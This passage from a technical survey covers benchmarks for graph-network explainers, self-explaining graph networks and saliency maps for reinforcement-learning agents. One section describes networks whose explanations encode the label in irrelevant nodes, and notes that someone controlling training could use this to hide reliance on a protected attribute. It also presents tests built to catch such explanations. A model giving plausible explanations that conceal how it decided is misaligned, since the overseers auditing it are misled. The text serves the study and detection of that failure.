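More recent benchmarks include GNNExplainer but tend to leave out attention. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) replaces synthetic graphs with 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks whose answers follow from the molecules' structure. In the easiest, the model must detect a single kind of atom, such as boron. In harder ones, it must recognize an indole (two particular rings joined together), count rings, or find any of the patterns known as PAINS, which often cause false positives in laboratory screening.

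They also scored the molecules in which there is nothing to find. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom matters more than another, so an explainer should give all atoms similar scores. An explanation passes if none of its scores is a statistical outlier. Averaged over the seven tasks, the results for marking atoms were:

| Method | GIN: AUROC when the pattern is present | GIN: share passing when it is absent | GAT: AUROC when present | GAT: share passing when absent |
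|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

On GIN, saliency is much better than GNNExplainer at finding the pattern, but it also highlights something in about half of the molecules that lack it. GNNExplainer highlights something in fewer of those molecules, but it barely beats chance at finding the pattern when it is present. On GAT, the two have similar AUROCs, and both usually highlight something even when the pattern is absent. In a bank, the equivalent error would be software that highlights edges as suspicious for an account the model has cleared.

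The explainers did even worse on bonds. On GIN, saliency had an AUROC of 0.61, GNNExplainer 0.52 and PGExplainer 0.37. Proszewska and colleagues think message passing is the likely cause, because it spreads information to neighbouring atoms and makes the source hard to locate. Consistent with this, some methods tended to mark atoms next to the correct ones.

Two other comparisons don't use planted answers. *Measuring What Matters* scores an explanation by its pertinence, which is the share of steps at which removing edges in the explanation's order, from the top rank down, lowers the model's output more than removing the same number in random order. A useless ranking therefore gets about 0.5 or less. For node classification with GCNs and GATs, Integrated Gradients got 0.87 on edges, saliency 0.68 and GNNExplainer 0.54. Integrated Gradients may beat saliency here because the test rewards only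 edges whose removal lowers the output, which favours a method that keeps the sign of each edge's effect.

GNNExplainer did far better on node features, with a pertinence of 0.90 against 0.61 for saliency. Users therefore have more reason to trust its list of important features than its picture of important edges, at least on networks like these.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022) judged gradients less favourably in *Probing GNN Explainers*. On nine real datasets, gradient methods did poorly on faithfulness, and randomly chosen edges did at least as well as some established explainers. The results need not conflict, because the tests differ. Agarwal and colleagues kept only what the explanation marked, for the original node and slightly altered copies of it, and measured how much the output changed. This tests sufficiency, while pertinence measures what happens when the marked edges are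 removed.

The type of network matters as much as the explainer. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and found that, for classifying whole graphs, GCNs were the easiest to explain and GINs the hardest. The paper gives no firm reason but suggests that developers may have tuned their explainers to GCNs, on which they tested most of them. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also got their best results on GCNs and found that most methods did worse on GATs. In the molecule benchmark, however, saliency located atoms better on GIN (0.82) than on GCN (0.76).

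The size of the planted answer also matters. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which presents the GraphXAI benchmark, includes a program that generates graphs with planted explanations of different sizes. The explainers it tested failed when the planted explanation was large. The planted answers in BA-Shapes and Infection are small (six-edge houses and short paths), so these tests may make explainers look better than they are.

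Across these studies, plain averaged attention identifies the planted answer poorly. GNNExplainer's edge scores do not reliably beat a simple gradient, despite the advantage Ying and colleagues originally reported. The results otherwise agree little, and a ranking of methods on one network and task is weak evidence about their ranking on another.

### When the model takes another route

Faber and colleagues object to comparing explanations with the planted part, because the model may not use that part even though it determines the label. If the model reaches the right label another way, a faithful explainer will mark what the model used and score badly, while an unfaithful one that marks the planted part will score well. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified, and later experiments show that most of them occur.

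A model that distinguishes graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B needs to detect only one of them. It can detect B and answer "A" whenever B is absent, using its bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input. An explainer will then fail to find motif A, because the model doesn't use it. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* reports something like this on a dataset where graphs in one class contain either a house or a grid and graphs in the other contain both. For graphs with both shapes, explanations that matched the planted answer also tended to preserve the model's prediction. For graphs with only one shape, closer matches to the planted answer were generally worse at preserving the prediction. The survey interprets this as a sign that the networks treat the one-shape class as a default.

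Models may also need only part of the planted answer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node in the house data, a triangle or a square is enough for the correct prediction. Suppose a model uses only the roof triangle, and an explainer gives those three edges a score of 1 and all others 0. This explanation is perfectly faithful. But the other three edges of the house tie with the irrelevant edges, so its AUROC is 0.75, below the 0.80 that averaged attention got on BA-Shapes.

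Node features can also let a network work out part of the label without using the edges that the explainers are supposed to find. To make training easier, Shin and colleagues gave each node in BA-Shapes its number of links as a feature. Within a house, the two middle nodes have three links each and the other three nodes have two, so this number partly identifies a node's label.

Some planted answers are too easy to find. If they always lie close to the target, an explainer can score well without using the model, either by marking the nearest nodes or by using personalized PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walk visits it when the walk keeps restarting at the target. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* adds that on some existing benchmarks even a random node or edge can recover the planted explanation.

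An explainer can also score low because the model hasn't learned the pattern the explainer is supposed to find. In the molecule benchmark, GAT's F1 score was 67% for indoles and 65% for PAINS patterns, compared with 98% and 93% for GIN. Proszewska and colleagues argue that GIN's high accuracy suggests it uses the right chemistry, but they concede they cannot guarantee this.

Finally, the architecture may make a model use parts of the graph outside the planted answer. Suppose the planted answer is the links to A and B, A and B each send a signal of 1, C sends 0, and the network averages its incoming messages. The average is 0.67 with C and 1 without it. C's link affects the computation, so a faithful explainer has to give it some weight, even though it has no bearing on the true label.

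### Better benchmarks and direct checks

Faber and colleagues recommend benchmarks designed to avoid these pitfalls. They built three, called Infection, Community and Saturation, and used them to test several gradient methods, GNNExplainer and another graph explainer, PGMExplainer. In Infection, they scored only nodes with a unique shortest path, which removes the redundancy of several equally short paths. The original version used four-layer networks to distinguish distances of zero to three hops from anything farther, so the model could use information from as far away as the task required. GraphXAI's generator is meant to avoid the same pitfalls with a wider variety of graphs.

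Such designs make a network more likely to use the planted route, but they do not prove that a particular network did, as the healthy neighbours in Infection show. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* therefore proposes working out a separate ground truth for each model. *Measuring What Matters* rejects planted answers altogether, on the grounds that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour even when the model relies on something other than the label's true cause.

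A simple check is to run the model on the planted part alone. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* did this with a dataset whose labels indicate whether a random graph contains one, two, or at least three star-shaped groups of nodes. Given only the stars, every network predicted "at least three", even for a single star. An explainer that marked exactly the planted stars would therefore have marked too little of the graph to reproduce the networks' predictions. But the networks had not been trained on graphs made only of stars, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the stars when the rest of the graph was present.

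Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues deliberately changed which features the model used. They trained networks to detect a chemical group P, and in successive training sets they increased the share of molecules with P that also contained a second group, Q. As the share grew, the networks got worse at recognizing molecules with P alone and better at recognizing molecules with both. A faithful explanation should then mark both P and Q, even though the label is defined only by P. CAM and Integrated Gradients followed the change most consistently.

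This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a match with a planted answer, because the researchers changed what the model relied on and checked whether the explanations changed with it. However, the training sets contained no molecules with Q alone, so a network could have switched to relying only on Q, and an explanation that also marked P would then be wrong. Running the networks on molecules with Q but not P would show whether this had happened.

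## When a self-explaining graph network gives a reason it did not use

A self-explainable GNN can predict accurately while showing nodes that have nothing to do with how it inferred the label. This can happen even though the network is designed to select a subgraph first and then predict from that subgraph alone. The design is meant to make post-hoc methods such as GNNExplainer, which try to recover what a finished model used, unnecessary.

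### The selector and the classifier

The network has two parts. The selector e takes in the whole graph G and outputs a subgraph R, which serves as the explanation. The classifier g takes in R and outputs the prediction:

R = e(G), prediction = g(R)

Training adjusts the selector and the classifier together. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced GSAT, in which the selector gives every edge a probability p. In each training round, the network keeps each edge with probability p, and the classifier predicts from the edges that remain. A penalty pulls every p towards a baseline such as 0.7. The explanation consists of the edges whose p still rises to nearly 1 because keeping them in almost every round improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

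Miao and colleagues argue that post-hoc explainers are at a disadvantage because they query a classifier that was not trained to predict from subgraphs. When they trained PGExplainer on MUTAG, its explanations were good for the first 5 to 10 passes through the data and then got much worse, although its loss kept falling. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, GSAT's subgraphs contain no patterns that are only spuriously correlated with the label.

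The self-explaining networks people use don't fully keep the unselected part of the graph from the classifier, so that part can still affect the output. This weakens the case for faithfulness, which assumes that the classifier receives only the selected part. With a baseline of 0.7, an unselected edge still reaches the classifier 70% of the time during training. In their 2025 comparison of faithfulness scores, Azzolin and colleagues examined three self-explainable designs, including GSAT. None had strict yes-or-no selection scores or gave unselected nodes less weight when pooling nodes for the final prediction.

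Better engineering can fix these leaks, but the selector still has access to the whole graph, so its choice of subgraph can itself carry information to the classifier.

### Comparison with random subgraphs

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues trained four self-explainable networks on two molecular and two synthetic datasets. They compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size, using Fidelity+, Fidelity− and a score similar to Fidelity− that uses the probabilities of all labels. They excluded two of the 16 network and dataset pairs because of poor accuracy, which left 14 pairs with three scores each, or 42 comparisons.

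The random subgraphs did at least as well as the networks' own explanations in 15 of the 42 cases. They did best on Fidelity+, where they matched or beat the explanations in 7 of 14. The most extreme case was PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs, where the network classified every graph correctly. Removing its explanations changed the outcome for 1% of the graphs, while removing random subgraphs changed it for 50%. But exactly 50% on a two-class dataset suggests that the network gave all the cut-up graphs the same label, so the random subgraphs may have scored higher because of the out-of-distribution problem.

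Of the four networks, only GISST selects a subgraph directly, as described above. Random subgraphs matched or beat its explanations in 4 of 12 comparisons. The other three networks compare the input with prototypes, which are typical examples learned in training, and translate the best match back into nodes and edges. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that this translation is inexact and may make the explanations less faithful. They call their results preliminary, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Still, a design that guaranteed faithfulness should beat random subgraphs easily.

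### A green node that stands for "red"

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, identify a more serious failure and illustrate it with a counting task. Each graph contains up to 100 red and blue nodes, linked at random. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, both without links, so their presence gives no information about the label.

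A self-explainable GNN can solve the task perfectly like this:

1. The selector compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. If blue is in the majority, it passes on the violet node. Otherwise it passes on the green node.
2. The classifier outputs 1 when it receives the violet node and 0 when it receives the green one.

The classifier uses only what it receives, as the design requires. But the decision depends on the red and blue nodes, and the explanation contains none of them. The selector does the counting and uses the green node to encode the result. Azzolin and colleagues call this explanation degenerate because it signals the predicted label but is unrelated to how the model inferred that label.

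The code is also arbitrary. If the two parts swap the meanings of green and violet, the network stays just as accurate, but the same explanation now comes with the opposite label.

Suppose every account in a bank's graph is linked to one address and one branch. A fraud detector could give the address as its reason for every account it flags and the branch for every account it clears, while basing its decisions on something else. An analyst might well accept a suspicious address as the reason and start investigating the other people who live there.

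Researchers had found the same problem outside graphs. *Hide&Seek* (2026) credits a 2021 paper by Jethani and colleagues with first identifying it in jointly trained selectors and classifiers. The 2021 paper also described a subtler version, in which one feature determines which other features matter. For example, a model might judge new accounts by their payments and old accounts by their address. If the selector shows the payments, the classifier can infer that the account is new, so the selector can leave out the account's age even though the prediction depends on it. This omission is harder to notice because the explanation shows something the model did use.

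### Why training can favour the code

Azzolin and colleagues prove that several common training objectives allow degenerate explanations. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the correct label.
- For each class, there is a different node that appears in every graph, like the green and violet nodes.
- The selector gives each node either the full score or the baseline score, and nothing in between.
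- The selector has to select at least one node.

Under these assumptions, five designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach the lowest possible average loss with explanations that contain only the nodes that appear in every graph.

In most of these designs, the penalty that keeps explanations small causes this mismatch. SMGNN adds λ/n to the loss for every selected node, where n is the number of nodes in the graph and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Showing the green node alone adds λ/n, the minimum, because the selector has to show something. Showing 30 red nodes adds 30 times as much and cannot improve predictions that are already perfect. In GSAT, nodes at the baseline r add nothing to the loss and each fully selected node adds λ log(1/r), so showing one node again gives the smallest penalty. Neither objective penalizes the counting inside the selector.

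A second theorem drops the requirement that the same nodes appear in every graph. Irrelevant subgraphs can serve as the code if every graph contains at least one that stands for its class, no subgraph stands for two classes, and none is larger than the correct explanation. The loss is then no higher than the loss for showing the correct explanation.

Both theorems establish that degenerate solutions exist and that the objective doesn't rule them out, but not how often training will find one. They are also compatible with Miao and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns spurious patterns. A green node that is equally common in both classes isn't a spurious pattern, so the guarantee doesn't exclude it.

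### Testing the scores on explanations known to be false

Most checks of faithfulness scores start from an answer that the researchers believe to be correct. Azzolin and colleagues did the reverse and built a benchmark of false explanations. They trained GSAT, SMGNN and a third design, DIR, to predict accurately while showing irrelevant nodes:

- the green or violet node in the counting task
- background pixels in MNISTsp, a set of graphs made from images of handwritten digits
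- carbon or hydrogen atoms in MUTAG
- a comma or a full stop in SST2P, a set of short texts labeled as positive or negative

Accuracy was never more than about two percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and in three cases it was higher, so it did not reveal the problem.

Azzolin and colleagues then counted how many of these explanations each score rejected. A sufficiency score could try up to 50 of the changes it allows, and it rejected an explanation if any of them flipped the prediction or made it highly uncertain. The table gives the range over the three networks, and a good score should be close to 100%:

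| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− | Swapping the rest of the graph | Extension Sufficiency Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting task | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| MNISTsp | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
| SST2P | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

Each of the older scores rejected almost none of the explanations in at least one setting. The counting task shows why. Robust Fidelity− deletes edges, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. The swapping test replaces the unmarked part of the graph with the unmarked part of another graph with the same label, so the majority colour stays the same. Fidelity− keeps only the explanation. If that is the green node, no red or blue nodes are left, and the rule treats the tie as label 0, the original prediction.

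Necessity scores such as Fidelity+ have a different weakness. The green node is necessary to the classifier, which can't predict anything without the code. Removing the node changes the output, so the explanation scores well.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) of Azzolin and colleagues considers every graph G′ that contains the explanation R and lies within the full graph G:

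EST(R, G) = maximum of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here f is the whole network, including the selector, and d measures how much the output changes. A high value means the prediction can change while the explanation stays in place, so the prediction must depend on something outside the explanation. EST takes the largest change, not the average, because averaging over many harmless deletions could hide one that matters.

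There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the tester samples them. The tester keeps the explanation and keeps each node outside it with a probability of 50%. The tester then does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes and runs the network on the result. Azzolin and colleagues repeat this 50 times.

Random sampling helps explain why EST rejected only about half of the false explanations in the counting task. In a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes and the green node as its explanation, a random half of the nodes has a blue majority about 1.8% of the time, so 50 tries have a 59% chance of finding such a half. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, that chance falls below 0.1%, although deleting all the red nodes would show that the explanation is false. Azzolin and colleagues found that with more tries, EST's rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other scores' rates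 levelled off at about 17% or didn't improve.

A test that rejected every explanation would also do well on this benchmark. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained networks to show all the relevant nodes, such as every red node when the label is 0. EST rejected 1% of these explanations in the counting task and 1% to 7% on MNISTsp. The swapping test rejected 35% to 93% of them, so its 99% rejection rate on false explanations is much weaker evidence that it can tell false explanations from true ones.

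EST can still raise false alarms, since a graph with half its nodes missing may be out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept false alarms because they consider approving a deceptive explanation worse.

EST also can't detect padding, because adding irrelevant nodes to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient. In the running example, EST accepts both the link to A alone and the links to A, B and C together, as Fidelity− does.

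### Plausible explanations that hide a feature

A false explanation can look plausible. Azzolin and colleagues gave two corner pixels of each digit image a colour that revealed the label, to represent a protected attribute such as ethnicity. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to show only the digit as their explanation. Both networks were almost 100% accurate, and their explanations looked as a person would expect.

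Changing the corner colours to those of another digit cut accuracy to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Blacking out the digit cut accuracy to about 9%, roughly chance level for ten digits. The networks therefore depended on both the digit and the colour, but their explanations showed only the digit. EST rejected 54% of GSAT's explanations and 51% of SMGNN's, while Robust Fidelity− rejected 16% and 0%.

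Someone who controls training could use this to hide a network's reliance on a protected attribute. Asking experts whether the explanations look right, or comparing them with planted answers, would not reveal the reliance.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Degenerate explanations would matter less if they appeared only when someone trained for them. Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs with their normal objectives, choosing settings that encourage small explanations. They left out DIR on MNISTsp and MUTAG, where it predicted poorly. The last column describes the explanations in runs that they inspected:

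| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting task | GSAT | 100% | 59% | roughly one node of the majority colour |
| Counting task | DIR | 98% | 70% | the violet node for one class, roughly one blue node for the other |
| Counting task | SMGNN | 99% | 87% | the green and violet nodes for one class, nothing for the other |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 95% | 2% | the digit and some background |
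| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | background pixels |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 81% | 65% | single atoms, often carbon or nitrogen |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 78% | 75% | single atoms, often carbon or hydrogen |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84% | 0% | the whole text |
| SST2P | DIR | 83% | 50% | punctuation for one class, often stop words for the other |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83% | 4% | emotional words |

Self-explaining graph networks can therefore produce both good and degenerate explanations without any manipulation. GSAT found the digits in MNISTsp, and SMGNN found the emotional words in SST2P. But SMGNN marked the background on MNISTsp, so a design that gives sensible explanations on one dataset can fail on another. GSAT's 0% on SST2P is an extreme case of the padding problem, because its explanations left nothing out.

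GSAT's explanations in the counting task are an intermediate case. A single red node has the right colour but doesn't show that the network had to count all the nodes. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues inspected, EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations and Fidelity− only 0.9%. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves a related general result: for some tasks, the smallest subgraph that distinguishes the classes has no faithfulness.

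The evidence is weaker for MUTAG, where nobody knows exactly what the networks used. Single carbon atoms are poor evidence of mutagenicity, but EST could have rejected them partly because the molecules it tested were unfamiliar to the networks. The percentages also don't estimate how common the failure is in deployed models, because Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that favour small explanations. For SMGNN on MNISTsp, they made the penalties a hundred times as strong as in their standard training. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, which always keeps a fixed share of the nodes. When Azzolin and colleagues reduced that share from 50% to 1% in the counting task, DIR's accuracy fell by only about two points.

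### Attempts at a remedy

Relaxing the size penalty is not a complete solution. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, traced disagreements between explanations from different training seeds to weak penalties, which let redundant edges into the explanation. Very strong penalties can cause instability as well as degenerate codes. In an experiment with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* found that raising the penalty eventually made even the planted edges' scores unstable, while accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

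Azzolin and colleagues doubt that several other remedies from work on text carry over to graphs. One remedy is for the selector and classifier to share most of their parameters, but GSAT already does this and still gave poor explanations on MUTAG. Another is to train the classifier on randomly chosen parts of the input, so that it learns what those parts indicate instead of a private code. In the counting task, however, removing nodes at random can change which colour is in the majority, so the classifier would often learn from wrong labels.

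Another approach is to run the network on its own explanation and check whether it selects the same subgraph. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that this consistency is closely tied to faithfulness, and they propose training for it. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* uses the same idea without retraining, by lowering an edge's score if the score changes on the second run. This improved explanations across several designs and datasets and added only about 4–6% to the computing time.

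Both methods target edges whose scores depend on their surroundings, but the scores in a degenerate code need not depend on them. If the network in the counting task receives only the green node, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes, which is a tie, so it selects the green node again. The explanation is perfectly consistent even though it contains no information about the count.

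## How saliency and attention maps are made for reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents are harder to explain than a GNN that classifies molecules, partly because an agent's action probabilities, action values and state value each have their own map. The GNN makes one prediction per molecule, which researchers can compare with a label.

An agent's decisions also form a sequence. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they cover a whole policy, one stretch of behaviour or a single action in a given situation. Saliency maps explain a single action, usually by marking one frame of a game. But many agents have a memory that carries information from frame to frame, so an object seen in earlier frames can influence an action even if its appearance in the current frame doesn't.

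Finally, reinforcement-learning tasks usually have no labelled correct action. Several moves may be equally good, and a reward may arrive long after the move that led to it. Researchers therefore can't mark the right evidence in advance as easily as they can when they plant patterns in graphs.

### Gradients, blurred patches and masked objects

Jacobian saliency is the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues applied to an agent. If s is the screen, sᵢ is one pixel and a is the action the agent chose, then

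saliency of sᵢ = |∂Q(s, a)/∂sᵢ|

Jacobian saliency is named after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Like all gradient methods, it covers only tiny changes to the input, but the changes that matter in a game are usually larger, such as the ball being in a different place. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* adds that following the gradient tends to produce images unlike any real screen.

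The same work proposes perturbation saliency, which blurs one patch of the screen at a time. If I is the current frame and M is a soft spot centred on the chosen pixel (close to 1 in the middle and fading to 0), the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + blurred I × M

The network runs on both frames. Let zₐ be the logit of action a, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. The saliency of the patch is

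S = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where the sum runs over all actions. For the critic's map, the squared change in the estimated value V replaces the sum. The screens measure 80 by 80 pixels and the method tests every fifth pixel in each direction, so one frame takes 256 extra runs of the network.

Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a patch favoured the chosen action. Summing over actions hides which action changed. Blurring has no effect on a plain background, so the map can't show that an agent relied on a space being empty.

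The memory problem appears in Pong, where the agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. As the agent prepared this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploits a predictable opponent. However, the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map.

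Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, object that maps of individual pixels are hard for people to read. In a scene from Ms. Pacman, the Jacobian map showed a vague bright region but not which objects mattered. Their object saliency first finds the objects by comparing the screen with small reference images. It then paints over one object o with the background colour, which gives a new screen sₒ, and computes

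w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

The value of w is positive when the agent expects more reward from action a with the object present, and negative when it expects less. The method shows which object affects the expected reward and in which direction, but it can only mark objects for which someone has supplied a reference image. It also covers only the chosen action, although agents choose by comparing actions.

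### SARFA

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, illustrate the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop to b6. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount. Both earlier methods therefore mark the queen, although it plays no part in the tactic. Their own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two measurements:

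1. It turns the action values into shares with the softmax, P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. It then measures how much the chosen action's share falls when a region is altered: Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a).
2. It leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions in the same way, and measures how much they change relative to each other. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if nothing changes and grows with the difference. SARFA converts it to K = 1/(1 + D), so K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares.

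The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is high only if the region supports the chosen action and has little effect on how the other actions compare.

Suppose an agent in a maze can go left, up or right, and the values of these actions are 3, 1 and 1, so it goes left. The screen shows pellets to eat on the left, a ghost on the right and the remaining lives at the bottom. The table shows the action values after each region is hidden, and the resulting saliency scores. Perturbation saliency here uses the action values as logits.

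| Hidden region | Left | Up | Right | Perturbation saliency | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Lives display | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ghost | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.59 |

Perturbation saliency ranks the lives display above the pellets, SARFA ranks it below them, and object saliency can't distinguish between the two regions. Hiding the display lowers all three action values by 2, so the agent expects less reward but still prefers going left by the same margin. Ignoring the display, as SARFA does, is therefore correct if the question is why the agent went left.

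The method compares logits because they gave sharper maps, and this is part of the reason the display's perturbation score is high. If it compared action probabilities instead, the squared change would be 0 for the display, 0.15 for the pellets and 0.32 for the ghost. In an actor-critic agent, a region that changes only the expected reward belongs more naturally in the critic's map.

The ghost example shows a weakness in SARFA. Hiding the ghost is the only change in the table that makes the agent clearly prefer a different action, and it lowers the share of going left by more than hiding the pellets does (0.53 against 0.45). Yet SARFA ranks the ghost below the pellets, because hiding the ghost also changes how "up" and "right" compare. Puri and colleagues intend SARFA to work this way. In their chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive, and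 they call the pawn irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain what makes the chosen move good, but the pawn may well be the reason Stockfish chose this move over the other one.

SARFA scores also depend on the units of reward. If all values in the example were ten times smaller, an agent that always picks the highest value would behave the same way, but the pellets' score would fall from 0.62 to 0.09.

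Puri and colleagues compared the methods by asking three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. SARFA matched their marks best, and the harmonic mean did better than other ways of combining Δp and K. This is evidence that SARFA's maps are plausible, but the experts marked what makes a move good, and Stockfish may have chosen the move for other reasons. Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people solve puzzles.

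### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't alter the input. It starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's part among the neurons below that, until it reaches the pixels. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule:

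Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, qᵢⱼ measures how much neuron i contributes to neuron j, and the inner sum runs over all neurons k that feed into j. The fractions for each j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The result depends on how one defines q. For games, Beylier and colleagues count only positive contributions in every layer except the first. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 4, 2 and −3, so its output is 3. If its relevance is also 3, the rule assigns 2 to the first input, 1 to the second and 0 to the third, even though removing the third input would raise the output to 6. This version of LRP therefore misses evidence against an action, such as a ghost that lowers the value of going right. It divides up the network's actual output and doesn't measure how that output would change if something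 on the screen were different.

### Attention inside the agent, and human gaze

Some agents have an attention map built in, such as those in Mott and colleagues (2019) and in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019). The early layers of their networks turn the screen into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. An attention unit then gives each cell a weight that controls how much of its list reaches the later layers, and these weights form the map.

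As in GNNs, an attention weight doesn't show the size or direction of what it multiplies. Each cell in the map also depends on a larger area of the screen than it appears to. The Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* have no attention unit, but their four image-processing layers are typical in shape. These layers reduce the screen to a grid of 5 by 5 cells, and each cell away from the edges depends on a square of 31 by 31 pixels, about 15% of the screen. If an attention unit put all its weight on one such cell, the map still wouldn't show which object in that square mattered.

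Researchers sometimes compare an agent's map with where human players look. Beylier and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues, who found that the saliency maps of agents playing Atari games became more like human gaze during training, and that greater similarity was associated with better play. This is evidence only that the maps are plausible. An agent receives the whole screen at once and doesn't need to direct its gaze as a person does. A map might match human gaze because both pick out moving objects, whether or not the agent uses them. Similarity and skill could also be correlated only because both increase with training.

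### Following the maps through training

Beylier and colleagues also studied how maps change during training, but they compared them with the agents' behaviour instead of human gaze. They used LRP to compute the share of relevance that falls on each object in a game. They call these shares attention, although the agents have no attention weights. They tested the network on the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the shares had to come from the network.

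They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the shares of the ball and the paddle at first rose in all the agents, and those of the bricks and the score display fell, before the agents' results noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, but stayed at about 20% with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy and a value function together.

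To check whether this difference mattered, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them.

This is much better evidence than a match with human gaze, because it tests a prediction about behaviour. It also answers a doubt from the maze example. Standing bricks affect future reward, so they could have changed all the action values equally without affecting the choice of action, but the collapse in play makes that unlikely. However, an object's share of the relevance doesn't measure how much an agent depends on it. A2C and PPO agents gave the bricks about a fifth of the relevance but played almost as well when the bricks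 changed colour, perhaps because they used the bricks' positions and not their colour.

In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents still gave that ball some relevance, and they sometimes played it when they could reach only one ball. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences. Across the versions of the game, agents most often played the ball with the larger share of relevance.

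A third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen, and the agents relied heavily on signals about the arm's own position. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorized where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. The new agents gave the buttons a significantly larger share, but they scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for the originals, so the larger share did not mean that they had learned to use the buttons well. The experiment also did not move the buttons for the original agents after training, which would have shown whether those agents had memorized the positions.

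Beylier and colleagues also found the main Atari and Pong results when they replaced LRP with two gradient methods and with perturbation saliency. They confirmed the button result with one gradient method. This agreement makes it less likely that the patterns are an artifact of LRP.

### Policies that run on graphs

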